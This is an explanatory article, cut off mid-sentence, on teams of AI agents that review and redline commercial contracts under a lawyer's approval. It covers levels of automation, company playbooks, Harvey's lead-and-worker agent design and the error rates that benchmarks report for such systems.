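# Human-supervised teams of AI agents: how AI drafts and people approve, with legal contracts as the example

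## What the arrangement is and how contracts are negotiated

In a human-supervised team of AI agents, several agents do the routine part of a job and propose decisions, and a person approves, changes or rejects the proposals that matter. Agents are AI models that take several steps towards a goal on their own, using tools such as search and document editing. Commercial contracts are a natural example. *LLM Agents in Law* (2026), a survey of the research, counts contract review, drafting and negotiation among the core tasks for legal agents. It also notes that industry increasingly uses agents for these tasks, and its examples include Harvey, a company that offers customisable legal agents.

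In this arrangement, AI agents read the contract, look things up and write suggested changes. Usually a lead agent divides the job among worker agents and assembles the result. Their output is a proposal that has no effect outside the organisation until someone releases it. A person has the power to accept, change or reject it.

A lawyer can delete an agent's bad edit without consequence while the draft is still on the firm's own computers. Once the edit has gone to the counterparty (the other side in the negotiation), it may have conceded a point that is awkward to win back, and after both sides sign, it is binding. The approval gate, where the system stops until a person has decided, therefore has to come before the document is sent. The person approving it must see it by then and be able to block it, not just comment on it.

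Questioning a chatbot about a contract is different from giving the work to an agent. In *Introducing Agentic AI in Law*, an opinion piece from August 2026, Kapoor distinguishes the two by who decides what to do next. With an assistant, the lawyer gives one prompt at a time, chooses each task and carries the findings from one to the next. An agent receives an objective, such as finding what to push back on in a 150-page agreement before tomorrow's call. It works out the steps, changes the plan when it finds something unexpected, and consults the lawyer at review points set in advance.

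Supervised teams also differ from systems that act while a person only watches. In those systems, the AI sends its edit straight to the counterparty, and the lawyer learns of it from a log. The lawyer may be able to shut the system down, but cannot recall what it has sent. Under full automation, software could check, sign and file a standard confidentiality agreement without anyone having to look at it.

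### Levels of automation and the approver's role

The practice of grading how much a machine may decide comes from underwater robotics. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, an MIT technical report, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people control remote undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms. No robot could yet do this work alone, and they looked for designs between manual control and full autonomy, in which a person hands tasks to a machine and monitors it. According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they proposed ten levels of automation to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

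At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the human. The middle levels are the most relevant to contracts. In the condensed list that most later writers use, a computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, so a proposed edit waits for the lawyer however long that takes. At level 6 the computer gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. For example, an edit might go out at five o'clock unless the lawyer objects, even if the lawyer is in a meeting and hasn't seen it. At level 7 the computer acts first and informs the human afterwards. A supervised team needs level 5 or lower for anything that reaches the counterparty.

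The condensed list omits much of the original table. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues went back to that table in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011). It ran to three pages and listed the human's functions separately from the computer's, with "approve action" among the human ones. The table's title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", but a contract review has many steps, which can be automated to different levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens partly addressed this in 2000 by applying the ten levels to four types of activity: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. In a contract review, these would be finding the liability clause, comparing it with the company's rules, choosing a counter-proposal and sending it. A firm could automate the finding and comparing almost completely and still require a person's approval before anything is sent.

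Johnson and colleagues think levels are a poor guide to building teams of people and machines. In an objection that applies directly to contracts, they ask who holds the power when the machine filters the options and the person has no other way of knowing what they were. A lawyer who rules on the twelve clauses that the agents flagged has full authority over those twelve. The arrangement counts as level 5 even though, in practice, the lawyer has no authority over a thirteenth clause that the agents missed unless he or she reads the contract too.

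Shneiderman (2020) also objects to the single scale, because it makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions and argues for designs that are high on both. Supervised teams in law have roughly the same aim, since agents would do nearly all the reading and drafting while a lawyer would still decide on the terms. Whether a given system achieves this depends on what it shows the lawyer and how much time the lawyer has.

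*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides a more recent scale, which fits AI agents best. It defines five levels by the role left to the user. The last column below applies each role to a contract.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | In a contract review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request and carries out no suggestion without approval | The lawyer works through the contract and asks for wording for one clause |
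| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, edits the agent's output freely, can take over at any time | The lawyer handles liability, leaves the rest to the agent and rewrites its edits |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads; may have no way to edit directly | The lawyer comments on the draft and the agent revises it |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs sign-off on a consequential action | The lawyer sees one request, to accept a higher liability limit |
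| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log; has only an emergency off-switch | The agent negotiates and the lawyer reads about it |

Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. Even a very capable agent can be required to ask before every action. At least one risk framework, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), adopts all five levels and calls for stricter controls as autonomy rises.

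At level 4, the user is a fairly passive approver. The agent makes its own plan, shows it to the user only for transparency, and contacts them when it needs a password, hits a failure or needs approval for something important. Feng and colleagues consider this ideal for work with many lower-stakes decisions. They recommend level 1 for high-stakes expert work, where a lack of human involvement can have legal consequences.

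Contract work contains both kinds of decision, and supervised teams do not fit exactly into any one level. A lawyer who rules on every edit and rewrites the poor ones has the control of an operator or a collaborator, although the agents did the planning that an operator would do. A lawyer who sees only the three hardest clauses is much closer to level 4. For contracts, "approver" therefore needs a wider meaning than Feng and colleagues give it. Here it means the person who accepts, changes or rejects what the agents propose, whether that person reviews every edit or only a few. Sending a decision from the agents to the approver is called escalation, a word that legal departments already used for passing a problem to someone senior.

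### How a commercial contract is negotiated

A large customer that wants to buy a software subscription may send the seller its own draft of the agreement, when the seller would have preferred to start from its own text. Miller's *Contract negotiation tactics for in-house counsel*, written from experience as a general counsel (an organisation's chief lawyer), advises negotiators to work hard for control of the first draft. Large customers often get that control, and the seller's lawyer then has to find out how far the draft is from what the company can accept.

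The lawyer does this by comparing each clause of the draft with the company's playbook, its written rules on which terms it wants, will accept or must refuse. Where the draft departs from those rules, the lawyer proposes a tracked edit, called a redline. The marked-up document goes back to the customer, whose lawyers accept some redlines, reject others and add their own. The two sides repeat this until they have settled every point and sign. The process can be slow. Ironclad, which sells contract software, cites a 2025 benchmark report in which parties negotiated 70% of software-service contracts and took 40 days on average to complete one.

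A playbook typically gives three kinds of position on each important clause. For the limit on what the seller would owe if its software failed and caused the customer a loss, they might read:

- Preferred term: "The supplier pays no more than the fees it received in the past twelve months."
- Fallback position, worse than the preferred term but still allowed: "The supplier pays no more than twice those fees."
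- Dealbreaker, which the company must refuse even if it loses the sale: "The supplier pays for all losses, without limit."

If the customer's draft contains the unlimited version, the lawyer strikes it out and inserts the preferred term. If the customer refuses, the lawyer can offer twice the fees without asking anyone. But the customer may answer with three times the fees, which the playbook neither allows nor rules out, and then someone more senior has to decide. Companies that sell playbook software set slightly different limits on what a negotiator can accept without approval. Spellbook describes numbered fallbacks that a negotiator can work through before escalating. DocJuris' *How to Build a Contract Playbook* describes a middle position that reviewers can accept on their own and a fallback, which is the furthest point before an issue needs senior approval.

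Bloomberg Law, another seller of such software, recommends that a playbook also explain the reasons for each position, name the terms that are not negotiable, and state when to escalate and when to walk away. It advises companies to write the playbook for people who are not lawyers and to give the exact wording of each fallback. DocJuris also recommends text that negotiators can paste straight into a redline. This advice was meant for people, but it suits software well. A company that has followed it has put part of its legal judgement into written rules and ready-made sentences, so an agent can compare a clause with a rule and insert a sentence. A company whose experienced lawyers have not written down their rules has much less to give an agent.

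Rules for single clauses are not enough to negotiate a whole deal. Miller warns against resolving issues one at a time, because a side that has fully negotiated issues two and three, about which it cared little, can no longer trade them for what it wants on issues 18 and 19. Nothing should therefore be treated as agreed until everything is. Miller uses "playbook" to mean a document for one negotiation, which is narrower than a company's standing rules. It records both sides' positions on every issue, with a preferred "landing zone" and a walk-away point, and the team updates it after each round. Without such a document, an agent that checked every clause correctly against the standing rules could still offer three permitted fallbacks in the first round and get nothing in return, and an approver who accepts or rejects clauses one by one would have trouble noticing.

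### The older chain of approval

Long before AI, several people usually handled a contract in turn, though in a small company one person might do all the work. A junior lawyer compared the draft with the playbook and prepared the first redlines. A senior lawyer checked and corrected that work and handled unusual points. The business owner, meaning the manager who wanted the deal and would have to work under its terms, decided commercial questions such as price, delivery dates and how much risk to accept for the sale. Finally, the signatory, who had the authority to bind the company, signed the contract.

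Other departments took part when a clause concerned them. Bloomberg Law assigns payment terms and other financial obligations to finance, advice on security and data protection to information technology staff, and privacy and regulatory requirements to compliance staff. SpotDraft's *Contract Playbook* includes approval workflows for terms that need sign-off from legal, finance, security or leadership. These arrangements let a junior lawyer settle whatever the playbook allowed, so only the remaining terms needed senior attention.

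Supervised teams of agents keep this chain but use agents at its lowest level. Worker agents do the comparison and the first redlines, and the lead agent combines their work. The lawyer who approves it takes the senior lawyer's role, with the same legal duties of supervision. The roles of the business owner and the signatory don't change.

The arrangement differs from a junior lawyer working under a senior one. A junior lawyer has normally read the whole contract and can mention, unasked, that something seems odd. Over months, the senior lawyer also learns whose work needs a second look and on which subjects. Agents can produce redlines faster than any junior, so the senior lawyer may have more to review. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong, can then let an error through a review that looks thorough. Approval fatigue, the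 loss of attention that comes from approving many requests in a row, makes later decisions less reliable than earlier ones. Feng and colleagues leave open how designers should keep approvers from rubber-stamping and how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to ask about.

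## How a team of agents reviews and redrafts a contract

Harvey's *How We Rebuilt Playbook Review as a Multi-Agent System* (2026), written by the company's engineers, describes such a team in detail. Harvey's software checks a contract against a legal department's playbook and suggests redlines. It used a fixed sequence of prompts until agents replaced them in an April 2026 release, announced in Harvey's *Playbooks Revamp* (2026).

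An invented contract can show how the two designs differ. A company is buying software for $100,000 a year, and the supplier has sent its own draft. Four of the buyer's playbook rules apply.

| Subject | Supplier's draft | Buyer's playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the supplier's liability | 6 months' fees ($50,000) | Prefers 24 months' fees ($200,000); fallback of 12 months' fees ($100,000) |
| Losses from data breaches | Fall under the same limit | Must be exempt from the limit |
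| Assignment (transferring the contract to another company) | Supplier may assign it to anyone | Only with the buyer's written consent |
| Reporting a data breach | Within 30 days | Within 72 hours |

The rules on the liability limit and on data breach losses both require changing this sentence: "The supplier's total liability will not exceed 6 months' fees." Another company might accept it. For example, the sample playbook in *Claude Enters the Legal Market*, an article about a legal plugin for the AI model Claude, allows any limit from 6 to 24 months' fees.

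### The old design: a fixed sequence of prompts

In the old design, ordinary code sent prompts to a model in a set order, each for one narrow task. The first prompt checked whether the contract matched a rule's preferred term. If it did not, a second checked the fallbacks, and if none of those matched, a third checked the unacceptable terms. A search step then found the supporting text, and a final prompt produced a summary.

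Redrafting was a separate step. The model received one clause, the position to aim for and a list of the contract's defined terms, and returned a new version. The software compared the two versions and turned the differences into tracked changes. Harvey found this design cheap, predictable and easy to debug, but it had three faults.

Context was lost between classification and redrafting because the prompt that produced a redline did not include the reasoning behind the classification. Suppose a clause gives the supplier 30 days to report a data breach, starting only when the supplier has "confirmed" the breach. The model might notice this condition while classifying the clause. Without that finding in the redrafting prompt, it could change "30 days" to "72 hours" and still leave the supplier free to delay the confirmation.

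**The model could only change or delete the clause it was given.** It could not add a missing clause, move wording to the section where it belonged, or keep other sections consistent with the edit. If it changed the 30-day period and a security schedule repeated the old one, the contract would have two different deadlines.

**Contradictory suggestions.** The software evaluated each rule separately. For the liability sentence, the lawyer would get one suggestion with 24 months' fees but no exemption, and another with the exemption but only 6 months' fees. Accepting either would break the other rule, so the lawyer would have to combine them by hand.

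The old system also made too many edits, missed some problems and sometimes lost track of which side had written the draft. The engineers could raise individual scores by rewriting prompts, but they concluded that they had to change the design.

### The new design: lead and worker agents

The lead agent's prompt gives it the role of lead lawyer on the review. The lead agent assigns one playbook rule to each worker agent, and dozens of workers can run at the same time. The workers all have the same background on the deal: which side they represent, whose draft it is, how strict to be and any special instructions. The software contract needs four workers.

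Each worker reads its rule, searches the contract and decides whether the contract complies. According to Harvey's *Managing Playbooks*, the software looks for unacceptable terms first. If it finds none, it marks a clause as acceptable when the preferred term is the closest match, as needing review when a fallback is closest, and as unacceptable when neither fits. It also marks a rule as unacceptable when a required clause is missing. The supplier's limit of 6 months' fees is below the fallback, so it is unacceptable.

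The worker then picks a position, either the preferred term or a fallback, and drafts its edits. It can look beyond the clause it started with, so if the liability clause refers to an exhibit, the worker opens the exhibit. Every part of the document has its own identifier, so the worker can cite or change a single sentence. Finally, it files a short memo with its classification, edits and reasons.

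Edits should be as small as possible, because the other side's lawyers will examine every change. For the software contract, the four workers might propose:

| Worker's rule | Proposed edit | Reason in the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on liability | Change "6" to "24" | The draft is below the fallback; this is the first round, so ask for the preferred term |
| Losses from data breaches | Add "except for losses from a data breach" | The draft has no exemption |
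| Assignment | Add "with the buyer's written consent" | The draft lets the supplier choose anyone |
| Reporting a data breach | Change "30 days" to "72 hours" | The draft allows ten times as long |

Each of the four worker agents edits its own copy of the contract so that none can overwrite another's changes, much as programmers work on separate branches of the same code. The software records every edit as a tracked change and labels it with the rule that prompted it.

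When the workers finish, the software merges their copies. The edits on assignment and reporting go into the merged document unchanged, because no other worker touched those sentences. The two edits to the liability sentence conflict, so the lead agent drafts a version that satisfies both rules: "The supplier's total liability will not exceed 24 months' fees, except for losses from a data breach." Finally, it checks that every rule in the review has a classification and matching edits.

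The new sentence follows the playbook, but it may not be a sensible opening demand. The supplier offered to pay at most $50,000 for any loss, and the buyer would now be asking for up to $200,000 for most losses and unlimited liability for data breaches. The lawyer still has to decide whether to ask for both at once or to offer the fallback of 12 months' fees in return for the exemption. That depends on how much personal data the software will hold and how easily the buyer could find another supplier, and the playbook covers neither. Harvey's engineers accept that a playbook cannot capture everything about a deal and want the system to send such decisions to a person with the reasoning laid out.

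If the lawyer chooses the fallback, the system can reuse the worker for the liability rule instead of starting again, because it has saved each agent's classification, chosen position and reasoning. The liability limit becomes $100,000, and the edits on assignment and reporting don't change.

The lawyer does this work in Microsoft Word. For each rule, the software shows an explanation and suggested edits for the preferred term and any fallbacks. The lawyer applies one of the edits and marks the suggestion as reviewed. Harvey tells users that "nothing is applied automatically", which puts the system at level 5 or lower on the ten-level scale. The software also drafts a comment for each change to persuade the other side to accept it. The lawyer has to keep these comments separate from the workers' memos, because the supplier could learn how far the buyer will go from a memo that mentions the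 12-month fallback.

### What the merge can miss

The merge detects two edits to the same text, but rules can also conflict without changing the same text. For example, if the supplier's draft defines a "data breach" as an incident that affects more than 10,000 people, both the exemption from the liability limit and the 72-hour deadline would be much weaker than the buyer intended. No edits would overlap, because none of the four rules concerns the definition. A worker could still find the problem by searching the contract, and the lead agent could notice it in the final pass, but both would have to connect clauses that are many pages apart. Models have done poorly at this. In *COMPACT* (2026), a test on compliance questions that each involved several clauses, leading models were only 34–57% accurate before extra training.

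The team can also miss terms that the playbook does not mention. For example, the draft might allow the supplier to train AI models on the buyer's data. If the buyer wrote its playbook before anyone worried about this, it has no rule about such a term, so no worker is assigned to check for it. The lead agent's final check ensures that the team has dealt with every rule, but it can pass a contract whose most dangerous clause falls under no rule.

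### Why use a team rather than one agent

The engineers considered three designs and rated them as follows.

| Design | Quality | Speed | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence of prompts | Moderate | Excellent | Low |
| One agent | Excellent | Unacceptable | Moderate |
| Lead agent with workers | Excellent | Good | High |

The single agent had the whole contract and playbook, and it kept editing until the document met the rules. It received the same quality rating as the team. The improvement over the old system therefore seems to come mainly from using an agent that can search, follow references and revise its work. Dividing the work among several agents made the review fast enough to use. Harvey gives no scores for the single agent, so there could be a difference in quality too small to change the rating.

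It does give scores for the old system and the team:

| Measure | Old system | Team of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classification | 59% | 77% |
| Redline score | 53% | 87% |
| Average time | 2.6 minutes | 3.8 minutes |

The engineers found no public test that covered the whole task, so they built one with the company's lawyers. It pairs contracts of various types with playbooks and covers hundreds of provisions. The risk classification score measures whether the system finds problems and assigns them the right level of risk. To score redlines, the lawyers wrote a rubric for each example listing what a competent lawyer's edit would contain in substance and style. Three leading AI models then graded each redline independently against the rubric, and the engineers combined the models' votes.

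Lawyers wrote the rubrics, which ties the scores to professional standards, and using three graders makes the scores less dependent on any one model's quirks. But all three models could still make the same mistakes, and the engineers do not report how often the models' grades matched a lawyer's. The redline score also does not mean that 87% of the edits were ready to send, because an edit can meet most of the criteria in its rubric and still fail the most important one.

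The classification score implies more work for the approver than the redline score might suggest. At 77%, a review against 40 rules would get about nine of them wrong, if the test is representative. The independent tests of contract AI in the next section are a better guide to how many errors remain.

The team takes 3.8 minutes, which is almost 50% longer than the old system but still much less than the 20 minutes to five hours that Harvey gives for a typical contract review. The 3.8 minutes does not include the time a lawyer then needs to check the result.

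The new design also needs far more computing, since every worker reads much of the same contract. To reduce this, the engineers arranged the prompts so that the system could reuse its processing of the shared text. Workers sometimes got stuck in a loop on an unusual clause, so the engineers set time limits and had the system retry only the affected rule. They also show each worker's result as soon as it is ready, so the lawyer can start within seconds. A lawyer who starts that early may see the edit raising the liability limit before the lead agent has combined it with the exemption.

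### When lead and worker agents suit the job

The same pattern is used outside law. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a lead agent that plans a research task and creates workers to search for different parts of the answer. On the company's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. These models date from 2025, and the test covered web research.

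Much of the advantage of such teams comes from processing more text. In a separate test of finding obscure facts online, the amount of text the agents processed explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic's teams used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as much. The engineers therefore recommend teams for valuable tasks that split into independent parts, and advise against them where agents depend heavily on each other's work.

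In contract review, workers can check the assignment rule and the reporting rule separately, but the two liability edits have to fit together. Harvey's design runs the checks in parallel and has the lead agent make the results consistent.

A playbook also makes the lead agent's job easier. In early versions of Anthropic's system, the lead agent gave short, vague instructions. On a question about the semiconductor shortage, one worker explored the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. With a playbook, the company's lawyers have already divided the work into rules, so the lead agent doesn't have to invent the tasks.

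### Answering questions about long agreements

A team can also divide the work by role. *PAKTON* (Raptopoulos, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers questions about a contract, such as whether a confidentiality agreement lets a company keep copies of documents. The system produces a report with citations and does not edit the contract.

Three agents share the work:

- The Archivist takes the user's question, asks for missing details and converts the contract into a tree of sections, clauses and sub-clauses. It stores each clause on its own, with the headings above it and with the sub-clauses below it, so that a search can find the clause together with its context.
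- The Researcher searches the stored text by keyword and by meaning, and a further model ranks the results by relevance.
- The Interrogator questions the Researcher, drafts a report after the first answer and asks follow-up questions to fill the gaps. It stops when it judges the report complete or reaches a limit set by the user.

For their main test, Raptopoulos and colleagues gave the system contracts paired with statements. It had to decide whether the contract supported each statement, contradicted it or did not address it. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61% when working alone to 80% within the system, while Claude 3.5's rose only from 79% to 80%. Across the ten models tested, those that did worse alone generally gained more, so the benefit may be smaller with today's much stronger models.

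Claude 3.5's overall accuracy stayed flat, but its score for recognising contradictions rose from 0.57 to 0.70 (1 is perfect), while its score for recognising support fell from 0.88 to 0.82. A lawyer checking a contract against company rules cares most about contradictions, so the system could still be worth using.

Search remained a weak point. Across four sets of legal documents, the system found more of the relevant text than earlier methods, but it missed about 10% when it returned 64 passages per question. If a missed passage contains an exception to the liability limit, the Interrogator can produce a report that is well cited but wrong.

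Raptopoulos and colleagues also asked 60 people without legal expertise to compare the system's answers to 15 questions with GPT-4o's. The participants preferred the system's answers on most criteria, especially completeness, but found GPT-4o's more concise. These preferences are good evidence that the system's answers were clear, but weak evidence that they were legally correct.

Other systems have several agents discuss the same question. In *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (2026), discussion changed 7.5–10% of the answers to legal questions, and roughly half of those changes corrected a mistake. Discussion therefore fixed at most about 5% of the answers, and it used more computing power. It seemed most useful where a clause had more than one plausible reading, so it may be best to reserve it for such clauses.

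### Revising a contract as a game

*RCBSF* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) organises contract revision as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move first, choosing it with the follower's best response in mind. The leader is an agent that lists the risks in a contract. The follower consists of a reviser, which rewrites the text, and a checker, which sends it back if a risk remains.

Let h be the leader's list of instructions and x(h) the revised contract the follower produces in response. The leader looks for the h that maximises a score, J(x(h), h), which rises with the number and severity of the risks removed and falls if the list exceeds a set budget. The budget discourages the leader from listing trivial problems.

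Xu and colleagues prove that under their assumptions the best list gives a higher score than no list. The best list cannot score lower, because the leader can always choose an empty one. It scores strictly higher if some instruction removes a risk that outweighs the instruction's drawbacks. The proof assumes that the leader finds the best list, but in the experiments the leader was a language model following a prompt, and it could overlook a risk or invent one. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how well the system works.

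With the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Chat in all three roles, the system resolved 84.21% of the risks. The same model resolved 70.81% when it revised the contract once, and 79.56% when it repeatedly criticised and revised its own draft without a leader. A single agent that checked its own work therefore achieved about two-thirds of the system's improvement over a single revision.

The leader's detailed instructions were the most useful part of its work. Each gave the type of risk, its location, the exact wording that caused it, an explanation and a suggested fix. When the researchers replaced the instructions with a general label for the type of risk, the system resolved only 73.15%. Without the exact wording, the share of unnecessary changes to harmless clauses rose from about 4% to 19%. Without a suggested fix, the share of failed repairs rose from about 7% to 20%, often because the reviser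 added a vague phrase such as "to the extent reasonable" where the contract needed a firm limit.

These scores come from an easier task than real negotiation. Xu and colleagues took 711 documents from public collections and had GPT-5 turn each into a standard template of at most 1,500 words. GPT-5 also listed the risks in each template and later judged whether the system had resolved them, so a risk that GPT-5 tends to miss would not count against the system. The researchers acknowledge that the clauses rarely conflicted with one another in complex ways. In documents longer than about 15,000 tokens (roughly 11,000 words), the leader sometimes reported a clause as missing when it was many pages away, and the reviser then added it again.

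The team also had no playbook. The leader looked for general legal risks, and part of the quality score rewarded contracts that were fair to both sides. A buyer that wants a limit of 24 months' fees would have to supply that number, because a contract with a 12-month limit could look balanced.

### Learning from past contracts

Companies that have not written down their rules may still have years of negotiated contracts. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Topollai, Dimlioglu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses such records from Con Edison, an energy company in New York. The system is a sequence of models rather than a team of agents. It extracts the clauses the other side has revised, and a classifier predicts which revisions the company would reject. For each of these, a search finds similar past revisions and related clauses in the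 same contract. A language model then uses them to draft a version the company is more likely to accept.

The researchers had only 20 negotiated contracts and 24 examples chosen by the company. They labelled a revision unacceptable if the negotiators later edited it and acceptable if they didn't, which produced 430 examples. That was too few to train on, so a model generated about 27,000 more.

The classifier was right on 84.7% of the real revisions. Two-thirds of those revisions were acceptable, so a system that accepted every one would have scored 67%. The classifier's score may also be too high, since the artificial training examples came from much the same set of real ones. In the redrafting step, the classifier accepted 81.9% of the new versions. But Topollai and colleagues had trained the language model to produce text that the same classifier would accept, so the figure does not show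 that Con Edison's lawyers would agree.

The classifier tended to have low confidence when it made mistakes, so the system can send uncertain clauses to a legal expert and handle the routine ones itself. Experts also make the final decision on high-stakes clauses. This works less well for changes in numbers. The system had trouble with a higher budget or a later deadline, which changes the meaning but barely changes the wording. The key changes in the software contract are of this kind, from 6 months to 24 and from 30 days to 72 hours, and an explicit rule handles them better than a search for similar wording.

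Harvey's *Contract Review Agents That Turn Past Deals Into Better Outcomes* (September 2026) describes newer agents that learn from signed contracts, existing playbooks and an interview in which an agent asks the lawyers how they negotiate. When a supplier pushes back, the agent shows how its proposal compares with terms the buyer has accepted before. If the last five confidentiality agreements all contained a term that the agent still flags, it recommends changing the standard. The legal team has to judge each recommendation, because those five agreements may reflect a change of policy or just five occasions when the company gave way from a weak position.

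## Which errors are left in the draft

By the time a contract reaches the approver, the agents have checked it against every playbook rule and drafted every edit, and some of that work is wrong. Harvey's system misjudged the risk in 23% of cases on the company's own test. Tests by other organisations give a better idea of how many errors remain and what kind they are. The kind matters as much as the number, because a lawyer will notice a wrong company name far more easily than a missing exception.

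### How much of the work comes out right

*Benchmarking Humans & AI in Contract Drafting*, which LegalBenchmarks.ai published in September 2025, compared AI tools with lawyers. According to LawNext, a legal technology blog, practising lawyers contributed 30 real drafting tasks, which were attempted by 13 AI tools and a group of in-house lawyers with ten years' experience on average. Automated scoring and expert reviewers graded 450 drafts, and a draft counted as reliable if it was factually accurate and legally adequate.

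The lawyers' first drafts were reliable 56.7% of the time, and the AI tools' averaged 57%. The best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 73.3%, compared with 70% for the best lawyer. That lead is one draft out of 30, so the study is weak evidence that AI drafts better than a good lawyer. It does give decent evidence that first drafts need checking, whether a lawyer or an AI wrote them. The tasks were of junior to mid-level difficulty, and the tools are now more than a year old.

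Newer models meet nearly all of the requirements in a piece of legal work but seldom meet every one. In May 2026 Harvey released its Legal Agent Benchmark, which has more than 1,200 tasks and 75,000 criteria written by experts, according to LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026). Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, ran 44 models on 120 further tasks that Harvey keeps private. An agent passes a task only if two AI judges decide that it meets every criterion. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), updated in November, the leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the criteria but passed 27.1% of the tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 16.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 5%.

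A model can meet 96.3% of the criteria but complete only 27% of tasks without a miss because the checklists are long. Harvey's benchmark has about 60 criteria per task. If the private tasks are similar, the model misses about two criteria per task. If those misses fell at random, only about one task in ten would be perfect, so the 27% figure suggests that they cluster in the harder tasks. An approver would find most of the work in order, but about three in four tasks would contain at least one error.

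Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) had found the same pattern in July with a different set-up. The best model met 93.6% of the criteria but passed 14.2% of the tasks. Both testers covered all kinds of legal work and gave the models only basic tools. In June, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) added 500 contract tasks to the benchmark in *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting*, but published no results for them.

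Scores on contract negotiation are lower. The companies Crosby and micro1 built RedlineBench, in which a model receives a software contract, its own side's playbook and a description of the deal, and returns a redlined document. Lawyers redlined the same contracts and turned their most important decisions into grading criteria, which three AI judges applied by majority vote. micro1 reports that GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 50.5%, and the other three models scored between 44% and 47%. All four models now have successors.

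A company may also choose weaker models to save money, since dozens of worker agents read much of the same contract. In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) had four cheap models write almost 9,000 clauses. Three AI models graded each clause from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (likely to end in litigation) on nine aspects of quality, and people reviewed about a tenth of the results. Each clause's overall grade was its worst one, because good grammar does not make up for an unenforceable term.

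About 59% of the clauses were rated level 3 or 4, meaning they were ambiguous, risky or possibly unenforceable. Only seven clauses reached level 5. Quality varied widely by model, with 42.6% of GPT-5.4 Nano's clauses ready to use, compared with 9.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's. The researchers aimed each prompt at a known type of failure, so ordinary drafting might go better.

### Tests by companies that sell the product

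Several of the most favourable results come from vendors. Thomson Reuters built CoCoBench to test its own legal agent, CoCounsel Legal. More than 100 legal experts contributed to it, and lawyers wrote the tasks and the reference answers. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) reports on 50 tasks that would take a lawyer about six hours each. CoCounsel finished each in under eight minutes, and experienced lawyers preferred its work to the reference answer on nearly 40% of them.

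This is stronger evidence than most because lawyers did the grading. But Alexander, who works for Thomson Reuters, does not say how many of the other 60% were worse than the reference rather than as good, and gives no error rate. The only task described in detail is a memo on an antitrust complaint, so the result is weak evidence about contracts.

LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026) compares the contract review software that LegalOn sells with general AI models in 3,282 pairs of reviews, using 21 guidelines that call for precise reading. An AI judge picked the better review in each pair without seeing which system had written it, and LegalOn's software came first. The general models had to check the contract against all the guidelines in a single pass, whereas LegalOn's software ran a separate check for each guideline, much as Harvey's worker agents take one rule each. The result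 may therefore show the benefit of checking rules separately more than any benefit of LegalOn's legal training.

Ivo, another vendor, had three lawyers score redlines of 19 real contracts without knowing who or what had produced each redline. Ivo's software scored clearly higher than Claude for Word and about as high as a lawyer with eight years' experience.

Guha, Zhang and colleagues explain in *There is no free benchmark* (*PNAS*, 2026) why it is unwise to rely on vendors' own test results. A vendor chooses the tasks, the sample, how each system runs and which figures to publish, and it can make each choice in its own favour without falsifying anything. In their example from legal research, an academic study found that a Thomson Reuters tool made things up in 33% of test queries. The company responded that its internal testing showed an error rate of 10%, but nobody outside could explain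 the difference without seeing that test.

They propose public benchmarking but find no institution well placed to provide it. Vendors have the money but also a conflict of interest. Law firms know how lawyers use the tools but have reason to keep what they learn from competitors. Academics are more independent but often lack access to the products, and if they publish a test in full, developers can train on it. Harvey's benchmark is a partial compromise, because outsiders run the private tasks and report the scores. However, Harvey wrote the tasks, and the scores are for general models, not the products that legal departments buy.

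### From visible errors to hidden ones

Wrong text is the easiest error to see. Examples are an incorrect number, company name or cross-reference, or a capitalised term that the contract never defines. A lawyer can find these by comparing the draft with another document or with the rest of the contract. One task in the LegalBenchmarks.ai study required company details from a screenshot, and every AI draft got them wrong or left some out, while the human lawyer copied them in full. On a task with a 10% penalty, one lawyer wrote 9%, a figure every AI tool got right.

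Agents that proofread will not reliably remove such errors. *ContractScrub*, a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tests the final check that lawyers make before signing. Experienced lawyers prepared contracts with misused defined terms, incorrect references and inconsistent wording. The test has 3,014 items across 44 contracts, according to *Thomson* (2026), a paper on training AI models that also uses it. Only one model found more than 60% of the errors, averaged across the categories. This is disappointing for a task that needs no outside legal knowledge, although stronger models have appeared since.

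The memos that accompany the edits can contain a subtler version of this error. Alexander warns about citations to real sources where the statement sounds right but the cited passage does not support it. In the software contract from the previous section, a memo might cite clause 14 as already exempting data breaches from the liability limit. Clause 14 is about data breaches, but it does not mention the limit. A lawyer would have to read the clause, not just confirm that it exists, to find the error.

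A missed clause is harder to notice because it leaves no redline. The approver sees a rule marked as acceptable, or sees nothing. LegalOn describes several ways in which general models passed clauses that they should have flagged:

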